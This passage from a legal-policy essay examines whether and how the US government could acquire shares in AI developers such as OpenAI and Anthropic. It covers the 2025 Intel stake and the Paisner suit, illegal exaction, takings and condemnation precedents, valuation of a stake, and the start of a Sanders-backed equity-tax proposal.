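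In the Intel deal of August 2025, the administration obtained a large stake without asking Congress. In November 2024, the Commerce Department had agreed to pay Intel up to about $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act as it built and modernised factories in four states. Intel had also won up to about $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. Its chief financial officer called the factory agreement "ironclad" that December. According to Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), the factory agreement did not mention giving the government shares and, as far as he knows, neither did the Secure Enclave award.

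By the following March, press reports suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might withhold promised grants. On 7 August Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. Tan visited the White House on 11 August. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10% of Intel, and that Tan had said he would consider it.

Intel's directors discussed the proposal on 14 and 20 August. Court documents obtained by WIRED describe a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). The board's minutes recorded that the terms were not attractive to the company in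 their current form. The directors approved the deal on 22 August.

Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, and the government agreed to release $5.695 billion of factory grants and $3.174 billion for Secure Enclave. The total of $8.87 billion works out to $20.47 a share and is about a fifth less than the $11 billion at which Trump valued the stock. Paisner calculates the 9.9% stake using Intel's share count before the deal. The stake is about 9% if the new shares are included in the count.

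The government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell that business. The government took no board seat, and with limited exceptions it must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends.

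The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that Intel was not insolvent, unlike General Motors and the insurer AIG when the government rescued them. The deal has been very profitable so far. The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* puts the stake's value at about $36 billion after Intel's strong first-quarter results in 2026.

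### Did the CHIPS Act allow it?

The administration has never published a detailed legal argument for the deal. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) reconstructs its likely argument. The CHIPS Act directs the Commerce Department to provide financial assistance that encourages companies to build chip factories. A related law lets the department enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. The department could argue that buying shares is a form of financial assistance. Harrell, who worked in the White House under President Biden, called that reading expansive but "not an implausible one".

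In 2022 Senators Sanders and Warren proposed an amendment requiring companies that received CHIPS money to give the government warrants or equity, but the Senate did not adopt it. Critics can cite this as evidence that Congress wanted grants and loans. The evidence is fairly weak, because senators could have opposed making equity compulsory while being content to leave it optional. The Biden administration took a milder approach, requiring companies that received more than $150 million to pay back part of any profits above their projections.

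The more serious difficulty is whether the government gave Intel anything of value for the shares. Paisner says it did not, because it had already promised the money, and Trump's statement that the United States "paid nothing for these Shares" supports that argument. But Paisner's own figures suggest this is an exaggeration. By the end of June 2025 Intel had earned only $850 million of the $5.695 billion in unpaid factory grants, and it would have received the rest only as it met construction milestones. The deal gave Intel the money early and, as far as the law allowed, released it from its remaining obligations under the factory agreement.

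That answer helps Intel's directors but creates a problem for the Commerce Department. If Intel received real value, the department bought shares with money Congress had set aside for building factories, and gave up some of its power to insist that Intel build them. Harrell thought this contradicted the spirit of the Act but probably complied with its wording, since Intel had done some of the construction. If Intel received nothing, the department could not defend the deal as a purchase and would need some other authority for taking the stock.

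The Office of Legal Counsel has also made the department's argument harder. On 20 August 2025, two days before the Intel deal, it told the Commerce Department that creating Natcast had been illegal. In its opinion, the office called a CHIPS Act clause allowing "other transactions" the "antithesis of a specific authorization". The Intel stake was too small to need specific authorisation under the 1945 Act, so the opinion does not decide the matter. But the office supported its reading with Supreme Court decisions that refused to find sweeping powers in general language. Those decisions belong to the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise an agency to do something of vast economic or political significance. A challenger could cite them against the Intel deal, and with more force against a plan to take stakes across the AI industry.

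Some critics objected to the policy as much as to its legality. Shortly before the deal, ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) argued that the grants existed to offset the higher cost of making chips in America, and that demanding shares in return would defeat that purpose. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute called the deal "straight-up coercion", according to Rosciglione's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (2026). But Sanders quickly supported it. His side reasonably argues that taxpayers who help pay for a risky factory should share in the profits if it succeeds.

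### The stockholder lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel stockholder, sued the directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. He argues that the contract is void because no law let the department acquire the stock, and he wants a court to cancel the shares. He also accuses the directors of disloyalty. He says they gave in to "extortion" and feared that Trump would attack them as he had attacked Tan. He also says they benefited personally, because the government's promise to vote with them makes them harder to remove. He adds that Intel's law firm had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes the administration supported.

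Intel replies that its board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. But when it announced the deal, the company warned investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch might later find all or part of the transaction "unauthorized, void or voidable".

The case moved to federal court in Delaware on 10 April, and Intel and the government each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it on 21 May, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The court is due to hear it on 10 December 2026. The court could dismiss the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the stake is legal, for instance because Paisner did not first ask Intel's board to sue.

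### Which existing power could reach an AI developer?

Intel had a CHIPS Act grant that the government could withhold. OpenAI has no such grant, so the administration would need another basis for acquiring shares. The other federal stakes rely on several statutes, few of which suit a company that makes AI models.

In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to take stock and warrants worth 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, apparently under Title III of the Defense Production Act. Title III lets the president buy critical technology and expand the country's capacity to produce it "without regard to the limitations of existing law", although he still needs money from Congress. An AI model might count as critical technology, and the government could then try to buy shares along with computing capacity or model access. But because the clause is about purchases and investment, it would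 be an odd basis for accepting $42.6 billion of stock without paying for it.

The Defense Department later made a deal with the rocket-motor maker L3Harris. The administration has never publicly explained the legal authority for that department's investments, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Many other recent stakes are warrants attached to government loans. Some lending agencies have fairly strong authority to ask for warrants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*. In 2025, for example, the Energy Department obtained warrants for 5% of the mining company Lithium Americas when it renegotiated a loan.

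According to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), the government had also taken a stake in IBM by June 2026. IBM is a useful comparison because it is a large, solvent technology company. But if the government obtained the stake in return for chip or computing subsidies, it depends on much the same reading of the CHIPS Act as the Intel deal, and the government could not use the same method to get shares in a company that has not applied for a subsidy.

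Only one agency, the Development Finance Corporation, has a clear, standing power to own shares. Congress created it in 2018 to support development abroad, and allowed it to buy "or otherwise acquire" minority stakes. Harrell suggests that those words might let it accept shares that a company had promised to another agency. But a court would want to know how holding OpenAI's shares supported development abroad.

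| Power | Known or likely use | Could it reach OpenAI without a grant? |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | Intel | No, unless OpenAI sought chip funding |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | MP Materials | Possibly, as part of a purchase with money from Congress |
| Energy Department loans | Lithium Americas | Only if OpenAI borrowed from the programme |
| Review of foreign takeovers | US Steel's "golden share" | Only if a foreign buyer or investor were involved |
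| Development Finance Corporation | Projects abroad | Probably not |
| Commerce or Treasury gift power | No large gift of AI stock so far | Yes, if the transfer is truly a gift and helps the department's work |

An official could also ask for shares when negotiating a new defence contract. In 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A 5% stake in the company would be worth more than 200 times as much, so it would look more like a price for political goodwill than a term of the purchase.

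Congress could remove much of this uncertainty. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican from Ohio, has introduced a bill to renew the Defense Production Act and authorize equity stakes under it, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). Opponents of the existing stakes could cite the bill as a sign that current law does not allow them. The bill's supporters could reply that it only clarifies a power the government already has.

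### AIG and the illegal exaction claim

If the shares are not truly a gift, a court might treat the transfer as an illegal exaction. The closest case is *Starr International v. United States*. In September 2008, when AIG was about to run out of cash, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it $85 billion on condition that it give the government a 79.9% stake. AIG's board accepted. Starr International, a large AIG stockholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars.

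Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States, ruled in June 2015 that the government had exacted the stake illegally. He found that the statute behind the loan let the Federal Reserve lend in emergencies and charge interest, but not demand ownership of the borrower. In his view, the directors' vote did not make the deal legal, because their only alternative was bankruptcy.

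Wheeler nevertheless awarded no damages, because AIG's stockholders were better off owning a fifth of a company that survived. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and they would probably have lost everything.

In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. The court held that Starr could not sue over its own dilution because the claim belonged to AIG, which had issued the new shares. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. Starr had relied in part on the 2006 Delaware decision that *Brookfield* later overruled. The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal in 2018, so no appeals court has ruled on whether the government may demand shares in exchange for help that a statute lets it give. Starr's separate suit against the New York Fed concerned a controlling stockholder's duties.

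A healthy AI company would have a stronger claim to damages than AIG did. If OpenAI gave the government shares because officials were holding up a model, refusing might have lost it some months of sales but would not have bankrupted it. A court could therefore award it the value of the shares, perhaps minus whatever it gained from the earlier release. OpenAI would have six years to sue.

Such a company would find it harder to prove that the government had forced it to agree. Under the usual test for duress, it must show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no reasonable alternative and that the government's wrongful acts caused it to accept. Hard bargaining is not enough, nor is a threat to do something the government has a right to do. Shapiro's warning to Intel is useful evidence of pressure, but he also acknowledged that the board could say no. A threat to withhold grants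 that Intel had already earned would be much stronger evidence, because the government had no right to keep that money.

The company may not need to prove duress if an official charged for a permission without authority to do so. In *Suwannee Steamship v. United States* (1960), the old Court of Claims let a shipowner recover a payment that the Maritime Administration had demanded for approving the sale of a ship to a foreign buyer. Congress allows agencies to charge fees for services, but in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) the Supreme Court read that power narrowly, so that a fee would not become a tax. A fee for reviewing an AI model could cover the cost of the review and perhaps some of the value of the permission, but it is very hard to see how either could come to 5% of the company.

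### Conditions on permits

The Constitution also limits what officials may demand in return for a permit. A Florida landowner named Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land, most of it wetland. The local water district would approve the plan only if he either built on a much smaller area and gave up rights over the rest, or paid to improve public wetlands several miles away. He refused and sued. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such a demand must be closely connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. The rule applies even if the demand is for money or the owner refuses it.

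George Sheetz had to pay a California county $23,420 toward road improvements before he could put a prefabricated house on his land. The state courts excused the county from the test because its legislature had adopted a fixed fee schedule that applied to everyone. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exception.

A demand for 5% of OpenAI would almost certainly fail this test. The company would owe the same 5% whether its model was dangerous or harmless, and the value of the shares would depend on the company's expected profits rather than the harm the model might do. But both cases concerned permits to build on land, and courts have been reluctant to apply the test elsewhere. An AI company would have to persuade a judge that permission to sell its own product deserves the same protection. Its argument would be weaker if officials asked for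 the shares in return for a new grant, because nobody is entitled to a subsidy and the company could turn it down.

### Is it a bribe?

The harshest criticism of a voluntary transfer comes from Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They are law professors who designed the equity tax behind Sanders's bill, so they are defending a rival plan. They argue that a deal negotiated company by company would be "another form of corruption, with AI companies bribing Trump to stall regulation". In their view, OpenAI is making a trade even if the public never learns what it gets in return. They also expect the government would receive non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, which this administration or the next could give back without consulting anyone.

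The known facts do not support an accusation of criminal bribery. Federal bribery law forbids a company to corruptly offer something of value to influence an official act. It also covers some offers that benefit a third party instead of the official. But an openly announced transfer to the United States, from which no official gains personally, would look to most prosecutors like a settlement or a donation. They would be more interested if the shares went to a body controlled by an official's family or political allies.

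The objection is a more serious problem for the administration's legal authority. If OpenAI gives shares in exchange for lighter regulation, the transfer is not a gift, and the Commerce Department's power to accept gifts does not cover it. The department would then need a law that let it trade regulatory decisions for stock, and no such law exists. Keeping the gift separate from any decision about the company would best protect both sides. Different officials would handle each, the company would have no major approvals pending, and both sides would state in writing that nothing was promised in return. OpenAI was still waiting for a major approval when news of the 5% proposal broke.

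### Who could challenge a deal that both sides want?

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Ordinary taxpayers rarely have standing, because their complaint is the same as everyone else's. Individual members of Congress usually lack it too. The Government Accountability Office can publish an opinion that an agency broke the spending laws, but it cannot cancel the shares.

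The company that gave the shares has an obvious injury, but its managers agreed to the deal and would have to explain why their consent should not count. They are also unlikely to sue a government that regulates the company. A new board might be more willing to sue a few years later, particularly if the government had not kept its side of an informal bargain.

After *Starr*, stockholders must normally sue on the company's behalf, as Paisner is doing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon official welcomed his lawsuit for doing "what Congress seems unable to do". Intel has many stockholders, so one of them was likely to object. OpenAI has far fewer, and most of the large ones have business reasons to stay on good terms with the government. If all its stockholders signed waivers before the gift, there might be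 nobody left to sue.

A rival that refused to give shares could be the best plaintiff. Suppose OpenAI and two other developers each gave the government 5%, a fourth refused, and officials then held up the fourth company's model while approving the others. The fourth company could point to lost sales and ask a court to order the agency to ignore the shares when it decides. A company that had only lost customers to a competitor partly owned by the government would have more trouble proving that the government's stake caused the loss.

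An unauthorised deal would still be risky for the company even if there were no plaintiff to challenge it. Under *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), promises that officials had no power to make do not bind the government. A later administration could therefore try to keep OpenAI's shares while disowning a promise to vote with the board or to wait a year before selling. Intel warned its investors that its contract with the Commerce Department bound only that department, and that no other agency or branch of government had agreed not to challenge it.

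## Could the government buy or condemn the shares?

The government can buy shares from willing sellers, or it can condemn the shares and pay what a court decides they are worth. Paying full price avoids most of the company-law problems of a gift, but finding the money is hard.

### Three ways to buy

The government could join a funding round. As with any new issue, the company would need approval from its board and from any investors with vetoes or pre-emptive rights, and sometimes a stockholder vote. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, the $20 billion it is trying to raise would buy only about 1.6% of the company. To sell the government 5%, it would have to more than triple the round. OpenAI has already lowered its targets since September, when it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

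A listed company can also sell shares privately. Anthropic did so alongside its IPO, and the two sales raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The IPO raised $93.5 billion of that (1.127 billion shares at $83), so the private placement raised about $26 billion.

The government could buy listed shares on the market with only the sellers' consent. But a 5% stake in Anthropic is about 900 million shares, or four-fifths of the number sold in the IPO, so heavy buying would push up the price unless insiders sold too. A board that objected could also adopt a "poison pill", which lets every other holder buy new shares at a discount once one holder passes a threshold, often between 10% and 20%. The government could probably buy 5% against a board's wishes, but not 50%.

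The third method is a tender offer, in which a buyer offers all holders a fixed price, usually above the market price, for a limited time. The government could offer to buy only half the shares. If it wanted the whole company, it would then use a merger to convert the remaining shares into cash. In a listed Delaware company, the buyer can skip the stockholder vote on the merger if the board has agreed to it in advance and enough holders accept the offer. Without the board's approval, Delaware law generally forbids the company to merge with a holder for three years after that holder passes 15% ownership. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available.

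Two obstacles are specific to this case. Anthropic's founders could block a merger on their own because they control 50.1% of the general votes. The Treasury would also normally need to create a new company to merge with the target. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency cannot do that without specific permission from Congress.

### What a stake would cost

Anthropic's shares closed at $119.68 in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). With about 18 billion shares, the company was worth roughly $2.15 trillion. The table uses that figure for Anthropic and the $1.25 trillion target for OpenAI, without adjusting for any effect the purchase would have on the price.

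| Stake | OpenAI, existing shares | OpenAI, new issue | Anthropic, existing shares | Anthropic, new issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62.5 billion | $65.8 billion | $108 billion | $113 billion |
| 10% | $125 billion | $139 billion | $215 billion | $239 billion |
| 50% | $625 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $2.15 trillion |

Buying a stake through new shares costs more than buying existing ones because the state's money goes into the company and raises its value. For a 50% stake, the state would have to pay in as much as the whole company was worth before, leaving OpenAI with $1.25 trillion in cash that it might not know how to spend. Buying existing shares is the more sensible way to get a large stake. Half of each company would still cost $1.7 trillion in total, roughly what Social Security pays out in a year. All the federal government's company stakes together had cost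 only $27 billion by July.

Congress would have to appropriate the money and authorise an agency to spend it on shares. It has done both before. By the mid-1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created in the Depression, owned stakes in about half the nation's banks, as Harrell recounts. In 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and the Treasury used some of the money to buy bank shares.

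The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute for a new law. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, notes that Congress must authorise spending above $50 million under the relevant part of the Act, unless the president formally waives the requirement. He reports that the White House asked for an explicit power to buy equity in the 2026 defence bill but did not get it. The Senate's 2027 bill would grant that power, with limits on the amounts and industries. Press would confine such purchases to fields that lack private capital. It is hard to argue that AI is one of them when one company has just raised $119.5 billion.

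Federal budget rules also make buying shares politically harder. They normally count the full price of shares as spending, even though the government gets an asset in return, while a loan counts only for its expected cost. Congress made an exception for the 2008 bank shares and could do the same for AI shares.

The government can demand a discount, but a discount obtained under pressure starts to look like a taking. In the Intel deal, it paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, for a paper gain of $1.9 billion. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) argues that the government took that difference without compensation. But Intel's board agreed to the price, so a court would first have to find that the board's consent was not genuine.

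### When the government must pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property only for "public use" and only with "just compensation". Scholars agree on this basic rule but disagree about how broadly the clause applies. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, cites a joint explanation of the rule by Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, two property scholars who disagree about most other things.

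"Public use" is the easier requirement to meet. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously let Hawaii break up concentrated land ownership by taking land from large landowners and selling it to their tenants. On Oahu, 22 landowners had held 72.5% of the privately owned titles. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), a 5–4 majority accepted economic development as a public use. Taking shares for a fund that paid AI profits to all citizens would probably qualify. Taking them to pass on to favoured investors might not, because *Kelo* does not allow takings that use a public purpose as a pretext for private benefit.

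Compensation depends heavily on whether the government appropriates property or regulates it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a federal programme meant to support raisin prices by requiring growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to any leftover profit from the government's sales. An order requiring stockholders to hand over 5% of their shares would be hard to distinguish from the raisin requirement.

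Courts treat regulation more leniently. They generally weigh its economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose. In a brief opposing the drug company AbbVie, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a progressive legal group, argues that even this test protects owners too much, because the Takings Clause originally covered only direct appropriation.

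Technology companies have tried to use the Takings Clause against regulation. xAI claimed that California took its trade secrets by requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Lawfare, a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed. The closer comparison is the 2024 law that told TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a US ban. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, explains that TikTok called this a taking. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, largely because ByteDance could still sell the app for money. Shareholders would not have that option if a law transferred their shares to the Treasury without payment. Whether Congress could avoid paying by calling the transfer a tax is a separate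 constitutional question.

### Can the government condemn a share?

A government can condemn shares even though they are intangible. The clearest authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Offield v. New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad Company* (1906). The railroad leased a shorter Connecticut line and owned all but two of that line's shares. It wanted to lay more track on the line, which was part of a route between Boston and the West, but Offield, who owned the two shares, would not agree on a price. A Connecticut statute let a railroad that owned more than three-quarters of such a company take the other holders' shares at an appraised price if a judge found that this served the public interest.

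Offield argued that the railroad wanted his shares for private use and that the state was impairing his contracts. The Court rejected both arguments and said the appraisal would reflect any value his shares gained from the railroad's 99-year lease. The case concerned two shares in a regulated railroad, so it offers little guidance on taking half of an AI company. But Offield's shares went to a private company, so public use should be easier to show when the shares go to a public fund.

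### Why the president needs a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The mills kept their managers and workers, and the government planned to return the mills to their owners once the dispute ended. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures.

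Offering to pay the owners would not have solved the problem. In a separate opinion, Justice William Douglas reasoned that a seizure requires compensation and only Congress can provide the money, so only Congress can authorise the seizure. By the same reasoning, if the president ordered OpenAI's stockholders to surrender 5% and promised to pay later, he would be committing $62.5 billion that Congress had not approved.

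The government would almost certainly need a new act of Congress to condemn shares in a healthy American company. The general federal condemnation law covers only real estate. The Defense Production Act once allowed the president to requisition property for defence, but Press notes that Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009.

### General Aniline and Film

The government has seized nearly all of a company's stock before. General Aniline and Film was a Delaware company that made dyes and photographic film. A Swiss holding company, later called Interhandel, claimed to own most of it, but American officials believed Interhandel was a front for the German chemical group I.G. Farben. In February 1942 the Treasury took more than 90% of the shares under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and the government ran the company for the next 23 years.

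Interhandel sued in 1948 to recover the shares. The government owed nothing for them if they had belonged to a wartime enemy, but a genuinely Swiss owner could get its property back. Lower courts dismissed the case over missing bank records, and the Supreme Court revived it in 1958. Switzerland also brought its own case at the International Court of Justice. Interhandel and the government settled in 1963. The government auctioned the shares in 1965 for about $329 million, and Interhandel received a little over a third of the money.

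The seizure shows that the government can hold a large company's shares for decades and sell them at a good price. But it depended on the government's wartime power over foreign property. The modern counterpart of that power, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the government confiscate property only from foreign owners, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States. The government could not use it to take shares from OpenAI's or Anthropic's American stockholders.

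### Conrail

Congress took a different approach to the bankrupt railroads of the Northeast. The largest, Penn Central, had failed in 1970, and closing its lines would have damaged much of the region's industry. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 required the bankrupt companies to transfer the lines worth keeping to a new company, Conrail. In return, they would receive mainly Conrail securities, whose value nobody could predict.

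Creditors complained that they were losing good collateral in exchange for securities of doubtful value. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the creditors could sue the United States in the Court of Claims for any shortfall. Congress could therefore act first and let a court set the exact price later.

The dispute over the price lasted until the early 1980s. The government argued that the bankrupt railroads were worth only what they would have brought in a liquidation, while the former owners claimed several times more. Penn Central's successor settled for about $2.1 billion, including interest. The government put billions more into Conrail, then sold its 85% stake in a public offering in 1987 for about $1.6 billion. Congress could use the same structure for AI shares, but the government's argument for a low price depended on the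 railroads' insolvency, and a court would not value OpenAI as if it were about to close.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. In July 2008, as mortgage losses mounted, Congress let a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put either company into conservatorship, in which the agency takes over the powers of the directors and stockholders. The FHFA put both companies into conservatorship that September and then agreed, on their behalf, to give the Treasury senior preferred stock and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for a nominal price. In exchange, the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised.

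The private stockholders kept their shares, but in August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all future profits went to the Treasury. By 2019 the Treasury had put in about $191 billion and received about $301 billion in dividends.

Stockholders challenged this "net worth sweep" for more than a decade. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FHFA had acted within its powers as conservator, so the courts could not block the sweep. It also held that the limits on the president's power to fire the agency's director were unconstitutional, but it did not cancel the sweep on that ground. In a separate case, Fairholme, an investment firm, argued that the sweep was a taking. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for claims against the United States, rejected that argument in 2022. It held that the stockholders' claims belonged to the companies,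 and that the companies had lost the right to keep the government away from their property when they entered conservatorship.

Stockholders did better with a contract claim. By 2022 the only claim left in their Washington lawsuit was that the sweep breached the duty of good faith implied in their shares' terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). A jury awarded them $612.4 million in August 2023, and interest raised the judgment to $812 million, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The government appealed in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* and lost on 24 July 2026, according to KTMC (2026), which represented the stockholders. The appeals court held that *Collins* did not bar damages for breach of contract because it had dealt only with a statutory claim for an injunction.

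The $812 million is less than 0.3% of the dividends the Treasury received. The government did so well because a statute let its own agency consent on the companies' behalf, and because both companies were close to failure and depended on federal money. Congress could write a conservatorship law for AI companies, but using it to take shares from a solvent company would expose the government to a much stronger takings claim.

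### Market price, control and class of share

Just compensation is normally the market value on the date of the taking, meaning the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. For a listed company, the stock price is a good starting point, but the date can make a large difference. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 in late November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). A 5% stake would have cost about $66 billion at the low and $108 billion a few days into December.

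Buyers who want control usually pay more than the market price. If the government had to pay a 30% premium in a tender offer, half of Anthropic would cost $1.4 trillion instead of $1.08 trillion. Condemnation could save most of the $320 billion difference, because courts base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the taker's gain, and an investor who owns 1% of Anthropic doesn't control it.

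Two cases about New York City's reservoirs support this approach. In *New York v. Sage* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a lot that its owner had bought for $4,500 a few days before. Officials had set the award at $11,948.90, partly to give her a share of the value the city created by combining the land for its reservoir. The Court refused to let her share in that value. In *McGovern v. New York* (1913), the Court repeated the rule that an owner may not "take advantage of the necessities of the condemning party". So a stockholder whose shares would take the state past 50% could not charge extra for them.

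Holders who already have control are in a different position because they would lose it. If Congress took the single Class F share that gives Anthropic's founders their majority vote, a court would have to estimate how much a buyer would pay for control alone, since it has no market price.

For unlisted shares, an appraiser may also apply a minority discount, because a small holder cannot change the company's policy, and a further discount because the shares are hard to sell. When Delaware's Court of Chancery appraises shares after a merger, it gives each holder a proportionate part of the whole company's value, with no minority discount. A small stake in OpenAI could therefore bring more in a merger appraisal than in a federal condemnation, unless Congress chose Delaware's method.

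The class of share matters too, because the headline valuation of an unlisted company is calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest preferred share. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, two finance professors, studied the legal terms of 135 private American companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. In 2020 they reported that these valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, mainly because common stock lacked the protections of the newest preferred stock. The gap should be smaller for a company about to list, since preferred stock usually converts into common stock at an IPO.

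### When the government moves the price itself

L3Harris's shares rose 11% when the Defense Department announced its investment in the company's missile business, Press reports. News of a compulsory purchase could just as easily make an AI company's shares fall. Courts try to remove both effects when they set compensation. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a rise in land values caused by the project that required the land, and in a 1961 case it said that courts must also disregard a fall caused by the prospect of the taking. If Anthropic's shares dropped from $120 to $90 because Congress was debating condemnation, the owners should receive about $120 per share. Proving the cause would be difficult, because the shares moved by more than that in under two weeks when no such plan was in prospect.

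Other government decisions are harder to separate from the taking. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes how the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after a dispute over its terms of service. If a decision like that lowered a company's value and the government later condemned its shares, the government would call the decision ordinary regulation that any buyer would take into account. The owners would need evidence that officials had acted to reduce the eventual price.

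The government may not have to pay for value that it created and could withdraw. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government condemned part of a ranch whose owners also had permits to graze cattle on federal land. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the award should exclude the value the permits added to the ranch. The government could make a similar argument about the part of OpenAI's value that depends on federal contracts it can cancel.

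Senator Sanders's moral argument would probably not reduce the award. He says that AI companies' training material has "essentially been stolen" from writers, artists and others. Any legal claims those people have are against the companies, and investors already allow for the likely cost when they price the shares.

### Two appraisals of the same 5%

Suppose Congress condemned common shares equal to 5% of OpenAI in December 2026, and the owners and the government each hired an appraiser. The valuations below come from press reports, but the two 20% discounts are assumptions.

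| Step | Owners' appraiser | Government's appraiser |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole company | $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's current target | $852 billion, the price investors paid in March |
| 5% of that value | $62.5 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Discount for common stock | None | 20%, or $8.5 billion |
| Discount for shares that are hard to sell | None | 20% of the remainder, or $6.8 billion |
| Award | $62.5 billion | $27.3 billion |

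The government's appraiser would say that $1.25 trillion is only an asking price, which OpenAI has already lowered once without completing the round. The owners' appraiser would reply that the March price is nine months old and far too low. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors had offered $1.2 trillion in September, when OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The owners could also object to both discounts because OpenAI expects to list within months. The owners have the better argument about the starting value, but a court could still accept a modest discount for the risk that the listing is delayed again.

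Once a court has chosen a figure, the losing side may find it hard to overturn. In *Roberts v. New York City* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an underestimate in a state condemnation violates due process only if the error is "gross and obvious". Federal appeals courts can review awards more closely, but they also defer to findings of fact. If Congress let the government take the shares immediately and pay later, as it did with the railroads, the government would be committed to the purchase before knowing whether the price would be nearer $27 billion or $63 billion.

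## How would a tax paid in shares work?

An equity tax would give the government shares without requiring it to buy them or agree on a price. The leading proposal, Senator Sanders's bill, developed from a 2025 article by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, but would take much more from AI companies than the article recommended.

### The original proposal

Most ideas for taxing AI involve cash. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists public ownership beside taxes on data centres, chips and AI companies' revenue. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, prefer shares, partly because a young technology company may lose money for years, and so pay no income tax, while its shares become extremely valuable. It can issue new shares even if it has no cash to spare. Issuing them also shrinks every existing investor's stake, including the stakes of investors whom the United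 States has trouble taxing, such as a Saudi state fund.

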